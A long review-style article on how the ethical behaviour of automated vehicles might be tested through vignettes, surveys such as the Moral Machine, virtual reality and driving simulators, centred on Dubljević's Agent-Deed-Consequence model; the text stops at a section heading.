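# Testing the ethics of automated vehicles in simulators, virtual reality and staged trials before public road use

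## The proposal to test ethical driving software before it meets the public

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The term covers levels 4 and 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no human help needed). Such vehicles already carry the public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had brought its driverless service to 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, based on state regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

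Some of what driving software does matters morally, such as how closely it passes a cyclist or which way it steers when no path is safe. Some philosophers and engineers therefore want automated vehicles to follow an explicit moral standard, such as a rule, a ranking or a limit on risk. Some of them also think developers should test such a vehicle in simulation before people have to share a road with it. Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, proposed a specific version of this in 2020.

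### Where a moral standard would sit in the software

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a pipeline. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks out where the vehicle can drive. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning software generates a path, and control software converts it into steering, throttle and braking. In *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023) place ethical settings in the planning layer. The planner can use only the information that earlier stages supply, so a rule that treats a malicious driver differently from a careless one is useless if the vehicle cannot distinguish between them.

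Newer "end-to-end" designs complicate this because they replace the separate modules with a single learned one, leaving engineers no obvious line of code in which to write a moral rule. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists lack of interpretability among the main difficulties of these designs. However, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), systems called end-to-end may still have a planning part and training objectives organized around the final driving behavior. Developers could presumably include a moral standard in those objectives, but a tester would then have to infer from the vehicle's behavior whether the training had worked.

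### The trolley problem

Much of the debate about what the standard should be grew out of a thought experiment. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. Anyone on the chosen track will die. Foot compared the driver to a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. In both cases one death would save five people, yet most people would tell the driver to steer toward the one man and would be appalled if the judge ordered the execution. Foot argued that the driver has to choose between two injuries and should do the lesser, whereas the judge would be injuring one person to aid others, and the duty to aid is weaker than the duty not to injure.

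Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, made the puzzle harder by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley kills the five, but the bystander has not killed anyone. Most of Foot's explanation therefore no longer applies, yet Thomson still thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, while a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to supply five patients with organs. Strictly, the trolley problem is to find the principle behind these differing verdicts. Cecchini and colleagues distinguish it from the trolley *case*, a situation in which someone must break a moral norm to prevent greater harm.

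Researchers on automated vehicles mostly adapted the case into a sacrificial dilemma, a forced choice in which someone is harmed so that others are not, and asked people what the car should do. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), found that participants morally preferred vehicles that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when the participants imagined their own child on board. Dubljević set out to reject the choice this kind of work produced, which was between a "selfish" vehicle that protects its passengers and property at all costs and a "utilitarian" one that minimizes deaths.

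### Dubljević's two demands

Dubljević (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, offers another moral standard and calls for testing it in a simulated environment. NC State's press release, *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don’t Address*, describes the call for research more fully, as two demands, one of which concerns experiments with people. Earlier experiments had given participants written information, and Dubljević wanted studies that use "more immediate means of communication, such as virtual reality" before anyone builds the findings into a vehicle. The worry was reasonable, because Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, later found that the effect of rule-breaking on moral ratings reversed between written and audio-visual versions of the same scenes.

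The other demand is that supposedly ethical vehicles undergo "vigorous testing with driving simulation studies" before they regularly share the road with people. Large numbers of automated vehicles have since come onto the road, so the demand now applies to vehicles or software updates that include an explicit moral standard.

The main reason for both demands is that people may try to exploit the software. A vehicle that only counts lives will do whatever spares the larger number, so anyone who knows this can influence what it does by changing how many people are at risk. The idea is older than automated vehicles. Foot considered the argument that a morality of outcomes leaves us "in the power of bad men", since a murderer who credibly threatens to kill two people could make it our duty to kill one. Thomson remarked in passing that the five people on the trolley track might be Mafia members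 dressed as workmen, who had tied the one man to the other track in the hope that a bystander would turn the trolley onto him. Software makes this kind of trick easier to plan because, as Dubljević points out, attackers could prepare by learning the limits and rigidity of the programs in the vehicles around them.

### The ADC model

Dubljević instead proposes using the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, which Dubljević and Eric Racine introduced in 2014 to explain how people reach moral judgments, as the standard. The model breaks a judgment into quick evaluations of the person's character and intentions (A), the act (D) and the outcome (C). Each evaluation is positive or negative, and together they yield an overall moral judgment (MJ), also positive or negative. The components correspond to virtue ethics (character), deontology (duties and prohibited acts) and consequentialism (the balance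 of harms and benefits).

Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, who also ran the first survey tests of the model, write the combinations as formulas:

- [A+], [D−], [C+] = [MJ+]. A well-meaning person breaks a rule and the result is good, as when a driver runs a red light to get out of an ambulance's way.
- [A+], [D+], [C−] = [MJ+]. A brave firefighter enters a burning house to save someone who dies anyway, and observers still approve.
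- [A−], [D+], [C+] = [MJ+]. An unsavory person does what duty requires, it turns out well, and people may forgive the character.

Three components with two values each give eight combinations. The model makes firm predictions for only two of them, that people approve when all three components are positive and disapprove when all three are negative. For the other six, the formulas record tendencies, and Cecchini and colleagues concede that it is "still unclear how the three components interact when they do not align". That is tolerable in a psychological theory but much less so in a planner, which has to act in all eight cases and needs to know how serious a breach or how bad an outcome must be to outweigh the other components. The model distinguishes high stakes, where lives are in danger, from low ones, but its notation includes no weights. Dubljević wants further experiments to find the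 weights people use, so calls for better studies of judgment are partly requests for numbers the software lacks.

Dubljević proposes giving vehicles only "functional equivalents" of moral evaluation, not programming intentions into them. Automated vehicles already have an equivalent of respect for the law (D), and software that detects people could limit how many a collision would hurt (C). To evaluate the agent (A), Dubljević borrows "identification friend or foe", a military technology that uses transponders to sort vehicles and aircraft into broad categories. Law-abiding road users would get the tag A+, people who break the law harmlessly would get A?, and those doing considerable harm, such as ramming pedestrians or fleeing after a crash, would get A−. An extra tag would mark a malfunctioning vehicle. *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, a later paper by Cecchini and Dubljević, recasts the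 three components for automated driving as driving style, compliance with traffic rules and the distribution of risk, all of which a vehicle could measure or control.

### Five attackers in a truck

Dubljević's main example in the paper is a vehicle attack like the one in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a 19-tonne truck into a Bastille Day crowd for almost two kilometers, killing 86 people and injuring 458. In his scenario, five attackers drive a truck along a two-kilometer stretch shared by pedestrians, ordinary cars and automated vehicles. They ram pedestrians and drive head-on at the automated vehicles.

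A selfish vehicle facing the truck can collide with it or swerve onto the sidewalk and hit a pedestrian. Dubljević calculates one death and $20,000 of damage for the collision, and one death and $100 of damage for the swerve, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian. A utilitarian vehicle also swerves, because a collision would kill five people in the truck and swerving would kill one on the sidewalk. It makes the same choice at every encounter, so the attackers can use other vehicles to kill pedestrians.

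Vehicles built on the ADC model would at first behave much like utilitarian ones, or like human drivers, and try to avoid any casualties. They would also record that the truck keeps breaking the law in ways that endanger life, and transmit this to other vehicles. Once the truck is tagged A−, empty vehicles would no longer swerve out of its way if that means breaking the law. Vehicles with passengers would no longer favor the five attackers over a single pedestrian because there are more of them. Empty vehicles may also form a roadblock, because stopping the killing matters more than the low-stakes harm of holding up traffic.

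The example shows that attackers can exploit a vehicle that does not account for intent. It is less convincing as a comparison between moral theories, because the ADC vehicles have more information. They store and share what the truck did a minute ago, while the utilitarian vehicle treats every collision as if it were the first. A utilitarian planner that had the same record and counted the attackers' likely future victims would also have reason to block the road. Dubljević allows in a footnote that a more complex utilitarian algorithm might do better, and says he knew of no work on utilitarian vehicles that considered malicious intent. The two approaches would still differ on whether an attacker's life should count for less, a moral question on which people disagree.

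The example also uses the ADC model oddly. When people judge someone with the model, the character, act and outcome all relate to that person. Here A− describes the attackers, while D− describes the automated vehicle's own illegal swerve. Experiments on how observers judge one driver do not obviously support a formula that combines one party's character with another's act. The tags also create a risk of abuse. Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles' signals of distress or urgency can be misused, and a forged A− could presumably deprive an innocent driver of protection.

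### A stalled truck on a country road

Dubljević uses a low-stakes case to answer an objection he anticipates, that a moral standard that mattered only in terrorist attacks would hardly justify fitting transponders to every vehicle. A freight truck has stalled on a country road with a no-passing line down the middle. A human driver sees that little is at stake, checks that the way is clear and goes around. By Dubljević's account, the utilitarian vehicle waits because no lives are in danger, and more automated vehicles queue behind it.

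With the tags in place, the truck's transponder would broadcast that it is malfunctioning, and the vehicles behind could cross the line if this would cause no immediate harm. In the best case, the people stranded with the truck would be tagged "friendly" and an empty vehicle might offer them a lift to the next town. Because people could fake a breakdown to capture a vehicle, Dubljević adds that an override might be needed to keep those passengers from taking control.

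The case is an objection to a vehicle that considers only lives, but not to utilitarianism as philosophers usually understand it, which also counts an hour's delay for a dozen people as a harm. An ordinary exception in the traffic rules (cross the line if the obstruction is stationary and the other lane is clear) would also solve the problem without a theory of moral judgment. Still, the example draws attention to situations that vehicles encounter far more often than they encounter attackers, and it is easy for testers to stage.

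### From how people judge to how a vehicle ought to act

The ADC model began as a description of how people judge. An old philosophical objection, usually traced to David Hume, is that a description of what is the case cannot establish what ought to be. Even if people reliably judge in line with the model, they might be consistently wrong.

Dubljević replies first with Kant's dictum that "ought implies can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so facts about human beings do constrain moral conclusions. Dubljević also argues that philosophers have rightly used the objection against racist and sexist arguments that present a social convention as a natural fact, but that it does not justify dismissing every argument that draws on evidence. Dubljević concludes that the model should be presumed sound and that critics must supply evidence against it, because people do judge in line with the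 model and it includes the intuitions behind three major moral theories.

This does not settle how a vehicle should behave. "Ought implies can" rules out only impossible standards, and the selfish and utilitarian vehicles that the paper rejects are possible. The presumption is also weaker than it looks, because the model's proponents do not accept all popular judgments. Cecchini and colleagues criticize an earlier survey, the Moral Machine experiment, for presenting characters by gender, social status and body shape, and hold that biased and discriminatory answers do not help to inform a vehicle's ethical settings. That seems right, but discarding some judgments as biased requires a moral standard that the judgments did not provide. Cecchini and colleagues also make the practical argument that consumers may refuse to use vehicles whose conduct offends them. This is a good reason to find out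 what people think, though a popular vehicle could still treat some road users badly.

### Two questions and the methods that bear on them

Testing therefore has to establish separately whether the moral standard is well founded and whether the vehicle's behavior conforms to it. A vehicle could follow a bad rule flawlessly, or break an excellent one because its sensors mistook a child for a traffic cone. Dubljević's demand for better studies of judgment concerns whether the standard is well founded, while the demand for driving simulation mainly concerns conformity, since the 2020 paper refers to simulating the programming of the model into AI "before actual people are impacted".

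It is hard to test whether driving software follows moral principles while people dispute what those principles should be. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, call testing the morality of driving software "nearly impossible" because there are no universal moral principles. They instead draw up a few widely shared principles and compare related scenes. For example, they change a pedestrian's age and check whether the vehicle's path changes when it should not. In one simulated scene, the vehicle hit a pedestrian and spared a boar, which broke the researchers' principle that human life comes before animal life. But they describe no moral standard built into the software, so the collision does not show that the software failed to meet a standard it was designed to follow.

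The names of the test methods are easy to confuse because "simulation" can mean either a person sitting in a virtual car or the vehicle's software driving through a virtual town.

| Method | What happens | What it can mainly address |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | Participants read a short description of a situation and judge it | Whether the standard matches people's considered judgments |
| Virtual reality | Participants watch or act in a computer-generated scene, on a desktop screen, in a projection room or through a headset | The same, with sights, sounds and sometimes time pressure |
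| Driving simulator | A participant drives or rides in a virtual car | What people do at the wheel, and how they react as passengers |
| Traffic simulation | The vehicle's own software drives among simulated road users | Conformity |
| Staged trial | A real vehicle meets an arranged situation on a track, in a car park or on a street | Conformity with real sensors, brakes and road surfaces |

The categories overlap in practice, since many driving simulators use a virtual reality headset and a staged trial with people in it can also record how they respond. Whether participants watch or act matters more than the category. In the virtual reality study that Cecchini and colleagues designed, participants only observe another driver. The researchers consider this the study's main limitation, because it collects participants' judgments of someone else's conduct but none of their own decisions. Neither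 judgments nor decisions settle what a vehicle ought to do, and where they differ, someone has to argue for one over the other.

Dubljević's group planned to collect judgments and then turn to algorithms, with "additional testing to see how those algorithms perform" (NC State, *ditching the trolley problem*, 2023). Test results could also prompt changes to the rules the software follows. If a simulated vehicle keeps exactly to its rule about no-passing lines and a long queue forms behind a stalled truck, the rule needs another look even though the software followed it correctly.

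## Written scenarios and online surveys of moral judgment

Researchers who use vignettes typically write several versions of a short story that differ in only a detail or two, randomly assign participants to versions and compare the ratings. Suppose two versions of a story about a driver at a traffic light differ only in whether the driver stops. If the driver who doesn't stop gets lower ratings, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the failure to stop is the cause. Someone watching real traffic could not be so sure, because drivers who run red lights may also speed and tailgate.

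Vignettes are also cheap. Researchers can show the same few sentences to thousands of people in many countries, which no laboratory with a driving simulator can do.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Awad and colleagues report that more than 2.3 million people took part. The scenarios are shown mainly as pictures, and users can click for a written description. In each one, an automated vehicle cannot avoid killing someone. If it stays on course, one group of one to five characters dies, and if it swerves, another group does. The user is asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and picks an outcome.

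The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or elderly
- women or men
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- people crossing legally or jaywalkers
- staying on course or swerving

A session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and software drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, so a user would almost never see the same one twice. To separate the factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each attribute contributes to a choice when many vary at once. For each attribute they calculated

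ΔP = P(spared, with the attribute) − P(spared, with its opposite),

averaged over everything else in the scene. For age, ΔP was 0.49 in favor of the young, which means that users spared the younger group about three times in four. The preferences for humans over animals, for more lives over fewer and for the young were the strongest. Users also favored people who crossed legally, and showed weaker preferences for women, fit people, people of high status, pedestrians and staying on course.

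Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. "Western" contains North America and much of Europe, "Eastern" includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and "Southern" is mainly Latin America plus France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The clusters also appeared among users who relied on the pictures alone, so translation differences do not explain them.

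The users were volunteers, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. A very large sample reduces random error but does not correct for who chose to visit the site. Awad and colleagues are somewhat reassured that their clusters match established cultural groupings. This match is decent evidence that the differences between countries are real, but not that the figure for any one country is right.

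The results also conflict with official guidance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that vehicles must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a vehicle kills a child in such a dilemma, but they do not conclude that the commission was wrong.

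### Philosophers judge a school run

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, used vignettes to study the ordinary driving that the Moral Machine leaves out. This was the first test of the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model in traffic scenarios. The 274 participants all had at least a master's degree in philosophy. The researchers expected philosophers to hold fairly definite moral theories, which would make it possible to check whether a person's theory changes how much weight they give to the agent, the deed and the consequence.

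In the Intersection scenario, a parent who is late for the school run meets a yellow light. Its eight versions vary whether the parent is caring or abusive, stops or accelerates, and gets the child to school on time or has a minor crash that makes the child miss school. The Pet scenario has the same structure. A man who is compassionate or resentful toward a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the animal hospital, obeys the rules or ignores a stop sign, and delivers the cat safely or causes an accident. Each participant read one randomly chosen version of each scenario and rated from 1 to 10 how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, both personally and for society. The two ratings agreed closely, so the researchers averaged them.

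All three components affected the ratings. Ratings were on average 2.73 points higher when the driver obeyed the rule and 1.08 points higher when the outcome was good. The published test statistic implies that they were about 2.1 points higher when the driver had good character. The effect sizes, reported as ω² (the share of the variation in ratings that a component accounts for), were 0.098 for the deed, 0.051 for the agent and 0.038 for the consequence. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

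However, the statistical model explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings for the Pet scenario, which was not significant, compared with about 49% for the Intersection scenario. When the researchers analyzed Intersection alone, the effect sizes were 0.15 for the agent, 0.12 for the deed and 0.04 for the consequence. The deed had a larger test statistic than the agent, so it is unclear which of the two counted for more. This study's evidence that the ADC model applies to traffic therefore comes mostly from Intersection, a single story about a parent and a yellow light.

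The study gives numbers for cases in which the components conflict, which a planner built on the model would need. Drivers of good character who obeyed the rule averaged 7.77, and drivers of bad character who broke it averaged 2.87. Drivers of bad character who obeyed the rule averaged 4.67, almost the same as the 4.59 for drivers of good character who broke it. A good outcome raised the average score by about 2.1 points for drivers of good character but only 0.8 for drivers of bad character, so a planner with one fixed weight per component would not reproduce these judgments.

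The philosophers' moral theories made no significant difference to the weights. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, a press release about the study, Dubljević calls the findings "consistent across the board" and concludes that the researchers can generalize them. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers sorted participants by their answers to an 11-item questionnaire and only 37 were in the deontological group, too few to rule out moderate differences. The 159 people in the virtue ethics group averaged 6.02 out of 7 on the items about character, but also 5.93 on consequences and 5.47 on rules, so some of them may simply agree with most statements about morality. The press release also doesn't mention that the Pet scenario failed.

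### Two options and a known outcome

In the Moral Machine, users chose between two outcomes and knew who would die in each. A vehicle's planner compares many possible paths using probabilities rather than known outcomes. Suppose one path carries a 30% risk of killing one person and another a 10% risk of killing three people together. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 either way, and a survey in which every death is certain gives no guidance on which is better. Awad and colleagues admit that the certainty is technologically unrealistic, and say they needed it to keep the project manageable.

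Participants in the philosophers' study could rate a wider range of conduct, but they too knew how the drive had ended. People often judge a risky act more harshly when it ends badly, a pattern that philosophers discuss as "moral luck". Part of the 1.08-point difference for outcomes may therefore reflect hindsight. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since a vehicle has to act on the risk it can calculate beforehand. Written scenarios can avoid it by stating, for example, a one-in-ten chance of a collision without revealing whether one occurs.

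### Treating people equally

The Moral Machine also lacked an option to ignore the differences between the people at risk. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding one. They recruited samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations and randomly divided the 2,352 participants who passed their attention checks into two groups. One group had to say, for example, whether vehicles should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other could also answer that vehicles should treat both equally.

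Of the participants who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When equal treatment was a third option, 97.9% chose it. Many people will apparently decide by gender if they must, but do not want cars programmed to do so. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every feature that Bigman and Gray tested except the number of lives. In a separate study, 89.9% of 993 participants would rather allow a vehicle on the road if it considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, than if it also considers age, gender and status.

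In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the answers. The first two mentioned killing and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound more pleasant. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run another study in which the third answer said that the vehicle should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted vehicles to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But Awad and colleagues point out that the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The most common answer on lawfulness also changed, and 53.1% now preferred to spare the law-abiding.

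Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set for each factor after finishing their dilemmas, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should not matter. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, status, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, but not for age, lawfulness, number of lives, or humans versus animals. This is useful evidence, though each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some answers away from the middle.

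The two methods therefore produced more similar results than the dispute suggests. People mostly wanted vehicles to save more lives and to ignore gender, fitness and status, whether they answered Bigman and Gray's questions or set the sliders. The results differed on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while Moral Machine users favored the young even on the sliders. It is hard to say why, because the samples and the questions both differed.

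The format of a question, as well as its wording, can change the answer. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments in which participants compared sacrificial acts by choosing between them, by rating each one, or by "matching", in which people typically supply the number that would make two options equally good. Responses to the matching task more often favored directly killing one person to save many over indirectly killing one to save a few. Judgments could reverse from one task to another, which suggests that people sometimes construct a moral judgment on the spot. A developer who relies on a single question format risks building that format's biases into the vehicle.

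### Asking the same person again

People can answer the same moral question differently when asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone could cause one death to save five people, and repeated them six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. About half the ratings changed on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not". In the well-known footbridge dilemma, 10% of participants crossed the midpoint and so reversed their verdict, as did 20% in another dilemma.

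*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) finds that answers to sacrificial dilemmas are about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, expanding an earlier design that had used fewer than 50 people. Participants answered six repeated comparisons twice in every session, over three to five sessions. They changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and were least consistent when several considerations conflicted. Considerations often conflict in traffic dilemmas too.

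How much inconsistent answers matter depends on how developers use them. If people waver at random, the errors mostly cancel out in a large sample and pull differences between groups toward zero. Random wavering therefore cannot explain a gap as large as the Moral Machine's 0.49 for age. It is a bigger problem for anyone fitting a vehicle to one person's views, such as a manufacturer that lets owners choose their own ethical settings. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on kidney allocation choices made 5% to 16% more errors when predicting the choices of people whose answers and decision patterns were unstable. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others changed in no clear pattern. A later answer deserves more weight if the person has thought the question over, but developers cannot tell who has from a record of choices alone.

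### Preferences and moral judgments

Cecchini and colleagues report critics' objection that the Moral Machine researchers treated personal preferences as moral judgments, even though a person can prefer an outcome without thinking it right. The objection is not entirely fair, because the site did ask what the car "should" do, but the results on social status clearly support it. Users' choices tended to spare people of high status, yet on the sliders the same users most often said that status should not count. Awad and colleagues accept that the choices may show an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a vehicle act on. The philosophers' study is better in this respect because its questions were directly about moral acceptability.

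Researchers can also infer little about a person's reasons from a choice. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* draws a comparison with housing: some people consistently live in apartments, but nobody concludes that they are following a principle of "apartmentness". It also notes that antisocial traits, including psychopathy, predict acceptance of sacrificial harm. A utilitarian choice (here, the option that harms the fewest people) may therefore come from concern for the people saved or from indifference to the person sacrificed. A developer can rely on choices alone for situations the survey covered. For new situations, the developer has to extrapolate, and people who gave the same answer for different reasons may then disagree.

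### Three kinds of realism

Sacrificial dilemmas are strange, so people's reactions to them may not apply to other situations. In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worry that these dilemmas may lack three kinds of realism. Experimental realism is how much a study engages participants and makes them take the task seriously. Psychological realism is how much it triggers the mental processes people use in real moral situations. Mundane realism is how closely the situation resembles everyday life.

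On the first two, Bauman and colleagues observe that people find these dilemmas "amusing rather than sobering". Cecchini and colleagues suspect that the Moral Machine has the same problem, and describe a "video game effect" when users choose whether an old woman or an infant dies. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and Warren, 2012), an earlier version of the critique, adds that variants of the trolley problem usually differ in several ways at once, which weakens even the control that is supposed to be the method's strength. This problem affects the Moral Machine and the ADC vignettes less because their designs vary each factor separately.

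Cecchini and colleagues mainly criticize a lack of mundane realism. They give three reasons why a vehicle's developers need data on ordinary driving. The first two, from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, are that the vehicle must be able to handle specific situations, such as merging or approaching a junction, and that its behavior follows general policies, so a small misjudgment in a common situation is repeated across a whole fleet. Cecchini and colleagues add that emergencies usually grow out of earlier bad decisions, so software developed only around emergencies could miss the warning signs, such as a car that keeps changing lanes without signaling.

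Awad and colleagues argue that society needs to agree on rules for deadly dilemmas, however rare they are. That seems right, but needing such rules does not make the dilemmas a good guide to everything else a vehicle does. In Chicago Booth's *If trolleyology really doesn’t address what it sets out to*, Bauman advises studying many kinds of moral situation, as realistic as possible, rather than fixating on any one. The philosophers' study is only a small step in that direction, because it used two scenarios and one of them failed.

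### The driver's character

In trolley scenarios, people choose between following a moral rule and getting the best outcome, without considering who is driving and why. Cecchini and colleagues consider this a serious gap because an automated vehicle may need to tell a distracted driver, whom it should avoid, from a malicious one, whom it should block. People may also see an automated vehicle as reckless or courteous based on how it drives, and trust it more or less as a result.

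The philosophers' ratings confirm that character affects moral judgment, but a vehicle could not easily use the kind of character described in these scenarios. Cecchini and colleagues hold that road users should be judged only on their character as road users, not on their private lives. Yet the bad driver in the Intersection scenario is an abusive parent, and the one in the Pet scenario resents a stray dog. No vehicle could detect either trait from the road, and most people would not want one to. The results therefore do not show how much weight people give to character that is visible in the driving itself, such as weaving through traffic or refusing to let others merge. All the drivers were also human, and Pflanzer and colleagues say future work must check whether people judge automated vehicles the same way.

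### The case for simple scenarios

Much of what critics call unrealistic in these scenarios is deliberate. Real crashes differ in speed, visibility, road layout and many other ways, so nobody could work out from a few hundred of them how much a driver's obedience to the rules affects moral judgment. Pflanzer and colleagues could estimate this because they kept everything else in the story the same. They also defend asking participants to judge as observers rather than decide as drivers, because other road users, the public and regulators will judge automated vehicles from outside.

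Written scenarios also let people judge without time pressure, which probably makes their answers a better guide than reflexes to what a vehicle's policy should be. A driver in an emergency has a second or less and may act by reflex. People who write rules for a vehicle do so months in advance and can consider the interests of everyone the rules will affect. A person reading a vignette is in much the same position. Philosophers who test a moral theory against particular cases likewise rely on "considered judgments", as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong explain.

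That argument depends on participants considering the question, and online participants often do not. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of 2,999 people from their main study for failing attention checks. Researchers could get more considered judgments by giving people opposing arguments and asking again later, but their samples would be much smaller.

### What a more vivid medium could cure

Virtual reality should help most with experimental and psychological realism. Cecchini and colleagues expect participants to take a vivid scene more seriously and to feel more of what they would feel in traffic. A virtual scene also needs less translation than a written vignette, and it can show a driver's character through the driving rather than through an adjective. Researchers could stop the scene just before a possible collision so that participants judge the risk without knowing the result, though a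 careful vignette can do that too.

Simulators and virtual reality would not remove the other limits of surveys. A participant who must steer a virtual car into one of two groups has no more chance to treat them equally than someone choosing between two pictures. Better equipment also does not make a far-fetched situation ordinary, and Cecchini and colleagues criticize earlier virtual reality studies of traffic for keeping to trolley-like cases. Researchers would still have to repeat the test to find out whether people stand by their answers, and ask separately whether a choice expresses a moral view. Participants who watch a virtual driver run a stop sign still have to answer a question about it, and their answers would still be sensitive to its wording.

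## Moral choices at the wheel of a virtual car

Participants in a driving experiment have to act, usually within a few seconds, and researchers record what they do instead of their opinions about it. Researchers at Osnabrück University in Germany ran two of the largest such experiments. Participants drove a virtual car toward obstacles in both lanes and had to hit one. The researchers suggested that the results could help program automated vehicles.

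### One session with the headset on

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, tested 105 people, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each participant wore a virtual reality headset and headphones and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated car on a two-lane suburban road. Participants first practiced changing lanes to avoid three pylons until they made no mistakes. The researchers told them that the outside screens would be off, so nobody could see their decisions.

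In each trial, fog hid the road ahead until an obstacle came into view in each lane, though sometimes one lane was empty. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups. The participant changed lanes with the arrow keys and could not brake. A rising tone signaled how much time remained, and the controls stopped responding about 15 meters before impact. Just before the collision, the picture froze and faded to black. Participants had four seconds to decide in one block of nine trials and one second in another. For each trial, the researchers analyzed which obstacles appeared, where the car started and which lane it ended up in.

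The researchers excluded four people, which left 909 trials at each speed. One had misunderstood the task. The other three went against the predictions of the researchers' model in more than half of their trials, so excluding them made the model look slightly better than it was.

### Putting a number on a life

The 18 possibilities (17 obstacles and the empty lane) make 153 pairs, far too many for one person to judge in nine trials. Sütfeld and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's choices and estimated a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life". In its simplest form, the model is

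P(spare i rather than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ))),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the two values. If they are equal, the probability is 0.5. If they are 2 and 1, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. With four seconds to decide, the boy had a value of 2.76 and the man 2.12, so the model predicts that participants would spare the boy 65.5% of the time.

The full version predicts the lane and has two more terms:

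P(drive left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−X)), with X = v(right) − v(left) + s·w₁ + w₂.

The value of the obstacle on the right counts toward driving left because driving left spares it. The term s·w₁ captures any tendency to stay in or leave the starting lane, and w₂ captures any general preference for one side of the road. Participants who had four seconds were somewhat reluctant to change lanes. The estimated effect, 0.47, implies that someone facing two equally valued obstacles would stay in the starting lane about 62% of the time.

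The gaps between these values show how reliably the group spared one obstacle over another. The values do not measure moral worth. Adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged, so the boy's 2.76 does not make him worth 1.3 men. The gaps would also shrink if participants hit the wrong key more often, even if nobody changed their mind.

On trials left out of the fitting, the model predicted 91.6% of choices when people had four seconds to decide and 80.8% when they had one. A model with a separate number for every pair did slightly worse, because 909 trials are too few to estimate so many numbers. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that one scale is enough to describe such decisions.

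However, an even simpler model predicted 91.2% of the four-second choices with only five values, one each for an empty lane, objects, animals, single people and groups. The high accuracy comes mostly from choices that hardly anyone would dispute, because random pairs usually come from different categories and few people would run over a person to save an object. The researchers had expected that accounting for differences within categories, such as age, would improve the predictions, but it did not. The four-second values imply that participants choosing between a man and a woman would hit the man 41.8% of the time, but they hit him in four of the five direct comparisons. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and there was little data on the comparisons that people argue about.

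### One second instead of four

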